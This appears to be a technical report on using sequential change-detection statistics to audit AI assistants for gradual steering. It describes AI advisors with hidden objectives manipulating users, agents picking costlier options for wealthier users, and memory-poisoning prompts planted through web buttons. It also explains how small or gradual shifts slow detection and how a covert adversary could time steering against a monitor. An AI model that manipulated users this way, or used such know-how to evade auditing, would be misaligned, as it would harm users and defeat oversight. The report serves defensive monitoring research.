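# Detecting gradual manipulation in AI assistants with sequential statistics

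## Gradual steering and why single answers do not reveal it

People now ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot which insurance to buy, which hotel to book and what to say to an angry friend. Anyone who can bias the answers can influence those choices. A developer or an outsider could shift an assistant's recommendations a little each week, and every answer along the way could still look like reasonable advice.

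Factories have long faced a similar problem. A bottling machine may start to overfill slightly long before any single bottle looks wrong, so inspectors weigh bottles as they come off the line and add up the evidence. Statisticians call such methods sequential because they involve reassessing the evidence after each observation instead of waiting for a complete sample. This report is about how well the same methods can detect an assistant whose advice is slowly moving toward somebody else's interests.

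### Steering and drift

Steering means systematically pushing an assistant's answers toward someone else's goal at the user's expense, whether or not anyone notices. Drift is a gradual change in how often an assistant gives each kind of answer, and it may be innocent.

Steering and drift can each occur without the other. If a developer makes an assistant favour one hotel group on launch day and makes no later changes, the assistant is steered but its answers don't drift. Drift can also occur without steering, for example when the assistant names the group more often because the group has opened forty good hotels. A test for change will miss the launch-day bias, but it will raise an alarm over the increase in mentions caused by the new hotels.

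*Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) describes 325,000 experiments on 13 AI agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programs for users whose personal data they could read. Without being instructed to, eight of the models systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made the same request, and some did so even after the user had asked for the cheapest option. Mireshghallah calls this steering. It is harder to classify under the definition above, because the user loses money but it is not obvious whose goal the agent serves, unless one counts the sellers. Nobody could have found the pattern in one answer, since an expensive flight can be a sensible suggestion. The problem becomes visible only when that answer is compared with the one a poorer user got to the same request.

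### Who can steer, and through what

The developer has the easiest access to the assistant. It writes the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally never see. Adding one sentence there can make the model favour a brand immediately. The developer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. The preference is then stored in the model's internal numbers, so there is no written instruction to find. A paying sponsor usually works through the developer, and the models often comply. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models it tested put company incentives ahead of the user's welfare in many cases where the two conflicted.

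Outside attackers have to use other routes. Many assistants fetch web pages before they answer, and whoever writes a page can hide instructions in it. Many also keep a memory of facts about the user that carries over between conversations, so a planted entry can influence every later answer. Attackers may also be able to tamper with training. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, list data poisoning, in which someone adds doctored examples to the training data, as one source of what they call hidden intentions. They add that ordinary training can produce similar behaviour unintentionally, as happened with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew after it became extremely sycophantic.

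There is good first-hand evidence that outsiders try to influence assistants through their memory. Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages that open the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. If the assistant complies, the note stays in its memory after the reader has forgotten the click. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts included whole passages of marketing copy. The technique takes little skill because free tools supply the code for the buttons.

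These are attempts, and Microsoft gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked on Copilot. The case shows that dozens of ordinary companies want to do this and have the means to try, but it is unknown how many recommendations they changed.

Planted memories are also hard to detect from outside. Each one affects only one person's assistant, so an auditor who opens a fresh account with an empty memory may get clean answers indefinitely. But the number of users who have clicked such a button can grow day by day, and thousands of abrupt changes in individual assistants would then add up to a smooth climb in the company's overall share of recommendations. A marketing firm can produce the same climb by publishing more pages each week, and a developer can do so by applying a new system prompt to 1%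 of conversations, then 2%, and so on.

### How much users notice

If users reliably noticed steering, there would be less need for statistics. The experiments suggest that most do not.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an early report of a randomized experiment that was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on September 14, 2026, with a new title and analysis. The 233 participants faced either financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional ones, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each participant completed three scenarios, for a total of 699 observations. Every scenario had four options, one clearly best. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

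The researchers used three advisors. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden objective, which they wrote into its prompt as a score: 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and 0 for the best one. The third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the PNAS paper, reports that the odds of preferring the inferior option rose roughly 5 to 8 times. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. Adding tactics to the hidden objective did not reliably increase the effect. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of people still called the advisor with only a hidden objective helpful, compared with 78.9% for the one that also used tactics and 97.5% for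 the neutral advisor.

Odds are easy to misread here. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) turned the result into people choosing badly five to eight times "more often", which is a different and much larger claim. The earlier analysis makes the difference plain. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral advisor and 42.3% with the plain hidden objective. That is about 3.3 times as often. The odds, the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, went from 0.15 to 0.73, a factor of five. (For the financial scenarios the 2025 version is less tidy: its abstract gives the neutral advisor's rate as 35.8% and its results section as 28.3%.)

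Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being prompted. In the financial scenarios, 13.2% of those with the plain hidden objective advisor and 28.9% of those with the tactical advisor did so, compared with none of those with the neutral advisor. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, against 2.5% for the neutral advisor. The decisions were also hypothetical, and the researchers measured stated preferences. Still, these advisors pushed at full strength within a single conversation, and someone moving an assistant by small steps would give each user far less to notice.

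*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a catalog of Kindle titles and picked one to receive. Some participants used a search engine and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a shopper who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

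| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored titles ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

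Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, and participants who reported no bias scored zero. Accuracy was low mainly because most participants noticed nothing. Only 22.3% reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it concealed its intent, but those who did notice could usually identify the sponsored books. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with the labels was not statistically significant.

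The 61.2% selection rate comes from the open chatbot, while the detection rate of under 10% comes from the concealed one. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, the open chatbot raised selection by 41 points and the concealed one by 21, so concealment roughly halved the influence. This is mildly encouraging for monitoring, since it suggests that a party who wants to stay hidden must accept less influence.

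Expertise does not seem to be much protection. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI agent. At each of several decisions, a coin flip had determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. The agent's influence would be hard to detect by inspecting answers one by one because none of them was wrong, although this was not steering, since both options were defensible.

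However, people do not always follow an assistant's recommendations. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants found AI advisors more convincing than human ones, but donated no differently from people who got no advice. Cheung mentions no hidden goal for the chatbot, so the result does not contradict the other experiments. It is a reason to distinguish a change in an assistant's answers, which a monitor can measure, from harm to its users, which someone still has to assess.

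### From one answer to many

No single shopper in the book experiment could see much, but the researchers had roughly 400 people in each condition and knew that chance would give 20%, so 40.7% was clearly not due to chance. Srivastav and colleagues point out that hidden intentions can look benign in isolation and add up at scale. They also found that the same model shows such behaviour in one run and not in the next. Automatic detectors that judge one answer at a time did badly even when the behaviour was overt. Simple text classifiers failed when it appeared in an unfamiliar context, and often flagged harmless answers that shared some vocabulary with manipulative ones.

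An auditor can learn little from one answer. Suppose a travel assistant names hotel group A in 20% of its answers to people looking for a place to stay, and an auditor sends it 1,000 such questions a day. Over 100 days, the share rises linearly to 25%. Group A's hotels are decent, and every answer that names them gives sensible reasons.

Suppose that before reading one answer from the last day, a user thinks it equally likely that the assistant has kept its old habits or now names group A 25% of the time. If the answer names group A, the user should raise the probability of a change from 50% to about 56%, because that answer is only 1.25 times as likely after the change as before. If it names another hotel, the probability falls to about 48%. Reading the answer more closely will not help much, because the change affects how often the assistant gives each answer and hardly affects what the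 answers say.

Counting answers to many questions can reveal steering that a single answer does not. The auditor's 1,000 questions are probes, meaning test questions rather than questions from real users. The auditor can send the same probes every day, so a change in the answers cannot come from a change in what people ask. In this example, the auditor scores each answer 1 if it names group A and 0 if it does not, and tracks this score, called the monitored feature, over time. The 20% is the baseline, the behaviour with which the auditor compares everything later. A fixed baseline is set at one date and does not change, while the auditor re-estimates a rolling baseline from recent data.

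Even if an assistant never changes, the number of times it names group A will vary from day to day around 200. If the answers are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 13. The climb adds only half a mention per day, which is too little to detect by comparing one day's count with the next. By the end, though, the assistant has named group A about 2,500 more times than it would have at the old rate.

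Suppose the auditor raises an alarm whenever a day's count passes 225. An unchanged assistant will exceed that threshold by chance about once every six weeks. Each time is a false alarm, an alarm raised although the monitored behaviour has not changed, and somebody has to investigate it. Raising the threshold to 240 would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, but the expected count does not reach 240 until day 80. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm, so at 1,000 probes a day, a delay of 80 days means 80,000 answers. With any given rule, making false alarms rarer makes the delay longer.

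The daily rule also wastes evidence, because the auditor restarts the count from zero every midnight. Forty days in a row at 210 would never trigger the rule, though an unchanged assistant would almost never produce such a run.

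## How CUSUM adds up small shifts

Statisticians call the daily rule a Shewhart chart, after Walter Shewhart, who introduced such charts in the American telephone industry in the 1920s.

Few methods detect big jumps better than the chart. In their survey of the field, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) cite a proof that no rule with the same rate of false alarms has a better chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. If the travel assistant's share for hotel group A jumps overnight from 20% to 25%, the expected daily count becomes 250, and an auditor with a limit of 240 has about a 76% chance of an alarm on the first day.

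Small lasting shifts take longer to detect. If the share moves to 21% and stays there, the expected count is 210, and the count passes 240 on only about one day in a hundred. The auditor waits around 100 days on average for an alarm, during which the assistant names group A about 1,000 extra times. Restarting the count each night causes what Xie and colleagues call "information loss".

### The evidence in one answer

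The British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It scores each answer by how strongly that answer supports "the share has changed" over "the share is still 20%". To compute the score, the auditor has to pick a specific alternative, say 25%.

As before, an answer that names group A is 1.25 times as likely if the share has moved to 25% than if it were still 20%. An answer that names another hotel is 0.75/0.80, or 0.9375, times as likely. Ratios from independent answers multiply, but sums are easier to handle than products, so the auditor takes natural logarithms. The resulting log-likelihood ratios are +0.223 for an answer that names group A and −0.065 for any other answer.

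One mention therefore cancels about three and a half non-mentions. When the share is 20%, there are four non-mentions for every mention, so the running sum falls by an average of 0.0070 per probe. When the share is 25%, there are only three, so the sum rises by an average of 0.0074 per probe. This average rise is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, between the changed behaviour and the baseline. It measures the average evidence the auditor gets from each observation after the change.

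D shrinks quickly as the shift gets smaller. For a move to 21%, it is only 0.00031. D is roughly the squared shift divided by 2σ², where σ² is the variance of a single score (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). A shift one fifth as large therefore gives about one twenty-fifth of the evidence per probe, so anyone who wants to steer the assistant unnoticed has a reason to use small steps.

### The running sum and its floor

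Because an auditor doesn't know when the change happened, they can't add up the ratios from that date. Adding from the beginning works badly. After a year with no change, at 1,000 probes a day, the sum would be about −2,600, and after a jump to 25% it would take most of another year to return to zero.

Page's solution is to track how far the sum has risen above its lowest point so far. This is equivalent to trying every possible change point and keeping the one that looks most suspicious. It sounds laborious but reduces to one line of arithmetic:

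W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of answer t), starting from W(0) = 0.

W resets to zero if the evidence since the best candidate date turns negative, because a new start date is then a better candidate. The auditor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Five answers in a row might mention another hotel, group A, another hotel, another hotel and group A. The first would lower W below 0, to −0.065, so W stays at 0. The second raises it to 0.223, the next two lower it to 0.159 and then 0.094, and the last raises it to 0.317. With a threshold of 8.9, which is about right for this example, an alarm would take forty mentions of group A in a row, or a little over a day of answers at the new rate of 25%.

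This chart detects only increases. An auditor who also wants to know whether the assistant has begun to recommend a hotel group less often needs a second chart, with the alternative set below 20%.

The main alternative to CUSUM is the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA. The auditor keeps a running average Z and updates it with Z(t) = λX(t) + (1−λ)Z(t−1), where X(t) is the new measurement and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1 and daily counts, today's count has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. Averaging cuts the random variation from about 13 mentions to about 3, so a lasting increase of 10 mentions a day eventually stands out. The EWMA is easy to explain and needs no assumed size of shift, as Xie and colleagues note. But choosing λ is similar to assuming a size, since smaller shifts call for a smaller λ, which gives older counts more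 weight.

Both methods apply beyond hotels. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes the same scheme for deployed language models in general: compute a score from each interaction, feed the scores into a running statistic, and set a threshold that controls false alarms. The score could measure refusals, factual reliability or differences between groups of users. Xie describes this as moving from "Is this answer good?" to "Has the system's behavior changed?" The second question is also the right one for detecting gradual steering.

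### What the theory guarantees

Two theorems show that CUSUM is more than a sensible heuristic. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, considered all rules whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ and looked for the one with the shortest average detection delay in the worst case. The worst case covers both the date of the change and the data before it. Lorden showed that simple rules, including Page's, come arbitrarily close to the best possible delay as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule achieves the best possible delay exactly, even when γ is not large.

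Lorden's criterion plans for the worst history before the change. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives it by supposing that the timing of the change can depend on the observations so far, in a way unknown to the inspector. This assumption is strange for accidental faults in a factory, but less so for a developer who can watch the same data as the auditor and begin steering just when W is at zero.

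This guarantee holds only if the auditor knows the baseline and the size of the shift, the observations are independent, and the change is sudden. Independence is plausible for probes sent in fresh sessions but less so for real conversations, where, as Xie stresses, each answer depends on earlier ones. Gradual steering, by definition, doesn't meet the requirement of a sudden change.

### How long the hotel example takes

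Suppose the auditor wants at most one false alarm per 1,000,000 probes on average, or one every 1,000 days at 1,000 probes a day. For a fixed shift and very large γ, the shortest achievable delay is about log γ / D. With γ at 1,000,000, the natural logarithm is about 13.8, so the formula gives about 1,870 probes for a sudden move to 25% and about 44,800 for a move to 21%.

Those figures are too pessimistic. Two closer approximations bring in the threshold:

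γ = (e^h − h − 1) / D

delay = (h + e^−h − 1) / D

The auditor solves the first equation for h and puts the result into the second. For a shift to 25%, h is about 8.9 and the delay is about 1,070 probes, or roughly a day. For a shift to 21%, h is about 5.75 and the delay is about 15,400 probes, or 15 days. The smaller shift has a lower threshold because W moves in smaller steps, so it takes longer to reach any given height by chance.

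The "−1" in the second formula comes from the floor, which stops early bad luck from pushing W below zero. As a result, the auditor needs about one unit less evidence on average.

Both formulas are approximate because they ignore how far W jumps past h when the alarm is raised. In the hotel example, this jump is at most 0.223 against a threshold of 8.9, so the error is minor. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) trace the formulas to earlier work by Khan and prove that, under certain conditions, they become exact as the changed behaviour approaches the baseline. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) explain that the same formulas are exact in continuous time for Brownian motion, an idealised random path without steps, where W does not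 jump past h.

The D in the formula for γ should be the average fall per probe before the change, 0.0070, while the D in the formula for the delay is the average rise per probe afterwards, 0.0074. Using both values changes the answer from 1,071 probes to 1,064. This difference is negligible for a shift this small, but the two values of D can be far apart for large shifts.

An auditor who doesn't want to rely on approximations can set h = log γ, which guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. With h at 13.8, the chart tuned to 25% would give a false alarm only about once in four centuries, but the detection delay would rise from 1,070 to about 1,740 probes.

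These are all averages, and single runs vary a lot. In an illustration by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a series shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, which is too small a change to see in a plot. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the shift 60 observations later. That was lucky, because the formula gives an average delay of about 230 observations. A threshold of 1 would have produced a false alarm at observation 112.

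### When the auditor guesses the wrong size

The 15-day delay for a move to 21% assumes that the auditor tuned the chart to 21%. A real auditor has to choose which shift to tune for before knowing what the developer or sponsor will do. The same kind of calculation gives the average wait when that guess is wrong. Each rule in the table gives a false alarm roughly once in three years.

| Share after a sudden change | Daily count above 240 | CUSUM tuned to 25% | CUSUM tuned to 21% |
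|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 100 days | about 70 days | about 15 days |
| 25% | 1.3 days | 1.1 days | 2 days |

A chart tuned to 25% is not much better than the daily rule if the share moves only to 21%. At that share there are still almost four non-mentions for each mention, so W keeps falling back to zero and reaches the threshold only through a chance run of mentions. The opposite mistake, tuning to a smaller shift than the one that occurs, delays detection by one day. This is a good reason to tune to the smallest shift that would matter to users rather than to the expected shift.

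However, a chart tuned that low needs an accurate baseline. Suppose the assistant's true share has always been 20.5%, but the auditor believes it is 20%. On the chart tuned to 21%, W then doesn't tend to fall, and false alarms occur about every 54 days instead of every 1,000. An error of half a point is easy to make, because a baseline estimated from ten days of probes has a standard error of 0.4 points. The auditor would therefore want to collect several months of data first, if the assistant stays unchanged for that long.

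### Steps and ramps

In the original example, the share rises in a straight line from 20% to 25% over 100 days, so there is no single shift size to tune CUSUM for. For the first few weeks, the share has barely risen, which leaves little to detect.

In the chart tuned to 25%, one mention balances three and a half non-mentions, so W begins to climb steadily only when the share passes about 22.4%, near day 49. An alarm will often come before then, because W's random rises above zero get larger as the share approaches that point. At a constant 22%, they would reach the threshold after about 10,000 probes on average. For the ramp, a rough calculation puts the typical alarm day in the late thirties, with a wide range from about day 20 to about day 50.

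If the shape of the change is known, it seems wasteful to rely on chance to detect it. When the share moves by b per probe, it has moved by bi at the i-th probe after the start, and that probe contributes about (bi)²/2σ² of evidence. Over n probes this adds up to roughly b²n³/6σ², so the evidence grows with the cube of time, whereas after a sudden step it grows in proportion to time. Here b is 0.0000005, and the expected total is 0.26 after ten days, 2.1 after twenty and 7.0 after thirty.

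Setting the total equal to log γ gives the delay for a statistic built to look for a linear trend:

n = (6σ² log γ / b²)^(1/3)

The result is about 37,600 probes, so the alarm comes near day 38. By then the share is 21.9%, and the assistant has named group A about 350 more times than it would have at the old rate. That excess would reach 2,500 by day 100. Like log γ / D, the formula is a first-order approximation and probably overestimates the delay.

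Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, derived the cube-root delay for groups of sensors on machines that slowly wear out, and proved that no rule can do better to first order. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, showed more generally that, whatever path the change follows, the delay is about the time it takes for the expected evidence to add up to log γ, provided the evidence grows fast enough. If the shift grows exponentially, as infections do early in an epidemic wave, the delay barely depends on how rare the auditor wants false alarms to be.

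Because of the cube root, if someone makes the ramp ten times gentler, the alarm takes only about 4.6 times as long, and the share has moved less than half as far by then as it would have on the steeper ramp. Parties who choose the size and speed of the shift with the monitor in mind are a separate problem.

A trend detector also can't use Page's one-line update. On a ramp, the meaning of today's answer depends on how long ago the ramp began, so every possible starting date needs its own sum. Liang and colleagues give an example with three made-up observations in which the best candidate for the starting date moves back from the second observation to the first once the third arrives. A detector therefore can't safely discard any candidate on Page's grounds. Instead, they search only a recent window of dates, and prove that this loses nothing to first order as long as the window is longer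 than the expected delay. For the hotel example, that means keeping more than 38 daily counts, which is easy to do.

Cao and colleagues advise against subtracting each observation from the next to turn a steady slope into a constant shift. Subtracting doubles the variance and leaves only the tiny slope as signal. When they tried it on simulated aircraft-engine data, the change almost disappeared.

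### One detector, several, or an estimate of the shift

The trend detector is not much faster than a good detector for sudden shifts. Cao and colleagues compared the two in simulations and found no significant improvement in delay, probably because a sudden step fits a ramp well. Algebraically, the best-fitting step starts a third of the way along the ramp and captures 8/9 of the evidence that the correct model would. The delay is then only about 4% longer, so detection comes on day 39 instead of day 38.

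A single CUSUM finds the best-fitting date for a shift, but only for a size the auditor has fixed in advance. The simplest way to avoid relying on one guess is to run several charts in parallel, for example tuned to 21%, 22%, 25% and 30%, and to investigate when any of them reaches its threshold. More charts mean more chances of a false alarm, so to keep the overall rate at one in a million probes, the auditor can set each of the four to one in four million. The delay then rises modestly, from 1,070 to about 1,260 probes for a move to 25%, and from 15,400 to about 19,800 for a move to 21%.

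The generalized likelihood-ratio (GLR) method estimates the shift from the data. At each step, the auditor calculates how much better every combination of possible change point and new share fits the data than "no change" does, then compares the largest value with the threshold. A related version averages over the possible shares instead of taking the best one. Neither version has to be tuned to a particular shift, but both need a somewhat higher threshold because a more flexible model also fits random noise better.

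The other objection to GLR used to be the computation it required, since the number of candidate dates grows with every observation. Romano and colleagues largely solved this in 2023 with an algorithm called focus. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, explain how it works for measurements with normally distributed noise. The algorithm applies Page's update to all shift sizes at once and stores the result as a set of curves, one for each candidate date. It deletes any curve that no later data could make the highest again. On average, the number left grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, so after 100,000 observations there are about a dozen candidates to check. Another version handles an unknown baseline, and Fan and colleagues add one for correlated data. They set thresholds by simulating many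 streams in which nothing changes, because the available formulas tend to be too cautious. This is easy for the travel assistant, because an unchanged stream is equivalent to repeatedly tossing a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

If an auditor doesn't know how fast an assistant might be steered, running a few CUSUM charts in parallel or using a GLR test seems better than relying on a single tuned CUSUM. Either will run on a laptop when the auditor tracks one feature with a daily count. Which one the auditor picks matters less than including small shifts among the shift sizes tested.

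The trend detector's one remaining advantage is that it dates the change more accurately. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, the methods built for sudden shifts were much worse at estimating when the change began. In the hotel example, a step fitted on day 39 would typically put the start at about day 13, although the steering began on day 0. An auditor searching the developer's release notes for a suspicious update would then look about two weeks too late.

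## Bayesian change-point detection and tests based on betting

A CUSUM alarm doesn't give the probability that the assistant has really changed. To compute that probability, the auditor has to estimate beforehand how likely a change is, then update that estimate with each answer. Albert Shiryaev found the best Bayesian rule for raising an alarm in the early 1960s.

### Shiryaev's rule

Suppose the auditor believes that before each probe there is a small chance ρ that the travel assistant switches from naming hotel group A in 20% of its answers to naming it in 25%. Let p be the current probability that the switch has already happened. The auditor updates p in two steps:

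- Allow for a switch just before this answer, which raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ.
- Multiply the odds, p/(1 − p), by the answer's likelihood ratio, which is 1.25 if the answer names group A and 0.9375 if it does not.

If ρ is 1/100,000 (one switch per 100 days on average) and p is 30%, an answer that names group A raises p to 34.9%, and any other answer lowers it to 28.7%. The auditor raises an alarm when p reaches a limit such as 95%. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that this limit keeps the chance of an alarm before the switch to at most 5%. Shiryaev proved that no rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

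Both results assume that ρ is right. *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* (2018) objects that ρ is "hardly known in practice", and that the rule does not limit the chance of a false alarm in the worst case. The 5% is an average over the change dates that the prior makes likely. Suppose the travel assistant never changes. By a rough calculation, an auditor who assumed one switch per 100 days will get a false alarm about once in five years, and one who assumed a switch every ten days will get one about every six months, although both waited until the calculated probability of a change reached 95%. Nobody has records of how often developers start steering their assistants, so it is hard to say which assumption is better.

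One way out is to let ρ shrink toward zero. The odds shrink too, but the odds divided by ρ approach a fixed quantity, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic:

R(t) = (1 + R(t−1)) × likelihood ratio of answer t, starting from R(0) = 0.

CUSUM uses only the starting date with the highest likelihood ratio, whereas R adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, proved that, for a given mean time to false alarm γ, this procedure minimises the sum of the expected delays over all possible change dates. It also has the shortest average delay when the change comes in the distant future, after many false alarms and restarts, conditions that fairly describe an audit that runs for years.

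Halme and Koivunen compared the rules in a simulation with γ set to 1,000 observations for each. CUSUM had the shortest delay in the worst case, a change at the start, while Shiryaev's rule and Shiryaev–Roberts were faster for later changes. The difference is small in the hotel example. At one false alarm per million probes, Shiryaev–Roberts would detect an immediate move to 25% in about 1,120 probes, compared with about 1,070 for CUSUM. It would detect a late move in about 990 probes, compared with about 1,000 for CUSUM.

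### Run lengths and hazard rates

Shiryaev's rule requires the auditor to know the new share in advance and allows for only one change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) removes both restrictions. The method divides the data into regimes, periods in which the distribution stays the same, and tracks the run length, the time since the current regime began. At each step the run length either grows by one or falls to zero. The hazard rate, H, is the assumed chance that it falls to zero. If H is constant at 1/λ, regimes last λ steps on average.

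The algorithm keeps a weight for every possible run length r. When new data arrive, it computes π(r), the probability that a run of length r would have given to those data, and updates the weights:

growth: new weight of r + 1 = old weight of r × π(r) × (1 − H)

reset: new weight of 0 = sum over all r of old weight of r × π(r) × H

Dividing each weight by their total gives the probability of each run length.

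Suppose the auditor enters one count per day and assumes a hazard of 1/100. The auditor's prior for a new regime is equivalent to 100 imaginary answers, 20 of which name group A, so the new share will probably be within about four points of 20%. The assistant has named group A 6,000 times in the last 30 days, or 200 times a day. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only two possibilities: the old regime continues (99%), or a new one starts tomorrow (1%).

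The next day's count is 250. That count has a probability of about 0.000023 under the old regime and about 0.0043 under a new one, where the share could have moved to any nearby value. The odds of a change therefore rise from 1:99 to about 1.9:1, a probability of 65%. A second day at 250 raises the probability above 99%. If the first count had been an ordinary 200, the probability of a change would have fallen to about 0.3%, because 200 is more likely under the old regime than under a new one.

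An auditor who builds an alarm on this algorithm should track the total probability of short runs, for example those that began within the past month. The probability of a run length of zero is uninformative because, with a constant hazard H, it always equals H. A run length of zero means that a new regime begins with the next observation, and the data contain no evidence about that observation yet.

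A probability of a change lets the auditor weigh the cost of an investigation against the likely harm of waiting, but it depends on the assumed hazard and on how likely each new share is assumed to be. With a hazard of 1/1,000, the first day at 250 would give a probability of 16% instead of 65%. With the original hazard but every new share from 0% to 100% equally likely, it would give 31%. The second day takes the probability above 99% in all three versions, so the choice of assumptions soon stops mattering in this example. A slow change supplies much less evidence per day, so the prior affects the probability for longer.

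### What happens on a ramp

Adams and MacKay assume that each regime has one fixed distribution. On a ramp no such regime exists, and the estimate for the current regime moves with the share. Suppose the travel assistant is stable at 20% for 30 days and then begins its climb. Thirty days into the climb the share is 21.5%, but the average over all 60 days is 20.4%. The share is therefore only 1.1 points above the estimate, compared with 1.5 points above the true baseline. Since evidence grows with the square of this gap, each new answer provides only a little more than half the evidence it would against the true baseline.

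In effect the method uses a rolling baseline. A long stable period before the steering helps, because it holds the average down. But once the algorithm has identified a new regime at 22% or 23%, it measures the next rise from there. An auditor could see a series of modest changes over a year without ever comparing the latest share with the first.

Browne (2022), in *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change*, tested this in a simulation. The mean of a noisy series stayed constant for 25 steps, fell by 0.04 standard deviations per step for 100 steps, and then stayed constant again. That rate of change almost exactly matches the hotel example's if each day's count is one observation. Averaged over 30 runs, Adams and MacKay's method raised the alarm 53 to 61 steps into the decline, depending on the threshold. By then, the share in the hotel example would have been about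 23%. The method reported one change, near the midpoint of the decline.

Browne's own model has separate states for "stable" and "gradually moving", and it needed only 22 or 23 steps. It had a large advantage because it was given the starting mean, as well as the slope to within 10%. A third model was given the exact levels before and after the ramp but was designed for a sudden jump between them. It took 60 to 65 steps, a common result of tuning a detector to too large a shift. The step-fitting detector in the previous section needed only about 39 days on such a ramp despite a stricter limit on false alarms, probably because it started from a known baseline instead of one estimated from 25 observations.

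### Repairs for gradual change

A regime can have a slope as well as a level. *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) compares "no change so far" with "one change, at some unknown date". Because it allows only one change, the data after the change can depend on the level before it. The model can therefore describe a line that bends without jumping, which Adams and MacKay's model cannot do because it treats regimes as independent. The data before the bend also effectively serve as a fixed baseline for the data after it.

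The resulting statistic is a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, averaged over the possible dates of the change. If all dates are equally likely, it is close to the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Yang and colleagues set the alarm threshold by running the method on data without a change. If the auditor does this and keeps the prior probability of a change constant, the value of that probability doesn't affect the test, because the threshold changes to compensate. The prior for the size of the change still matters because it determines which shifts the test detects quickly.

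Storing every candidate date takes more and more memory as the series grows, so the usual shortcut is to delete the least likely ones. This works badly on a ramp, because its true start can look unlikely until much later. In simulated series of 1,000 observations with a bend and a limit of 50 stored candidates, deletion left the estimated distribution of the change date about 430 observations away from the exact distribution. Bagel instead merges neighbouring dates that imply similar levels and slopes, which reduced the error to about one observation.

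Other variants let some quantities change within a regime, but this does not always help an auditor. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) lets the correlation between successive observations vary while each regime keeps one mean, which helps with dependent answers but not with a ramp. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (2024) includes a hybrid whose estimates drift between resets. Adapting can help such a model forecast well, but may also lead it to treat slow steering as normal behaviour. Browne encountered a similar problem when the model allowed too much random wandering and could hardly distinguish a stable series from a moving one.

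### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Bayesian methods need a model of how the assistant behaves and how often it changes. A newer family of tests uses a betting game instead. Anyone who believes that the travel assistant names group A at most 20% of the time should be willing to offer odds of 4 to 1 against the next answer naming group A. A sceptic starts with one dollar and accepts the bet repeatedly. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the claim.

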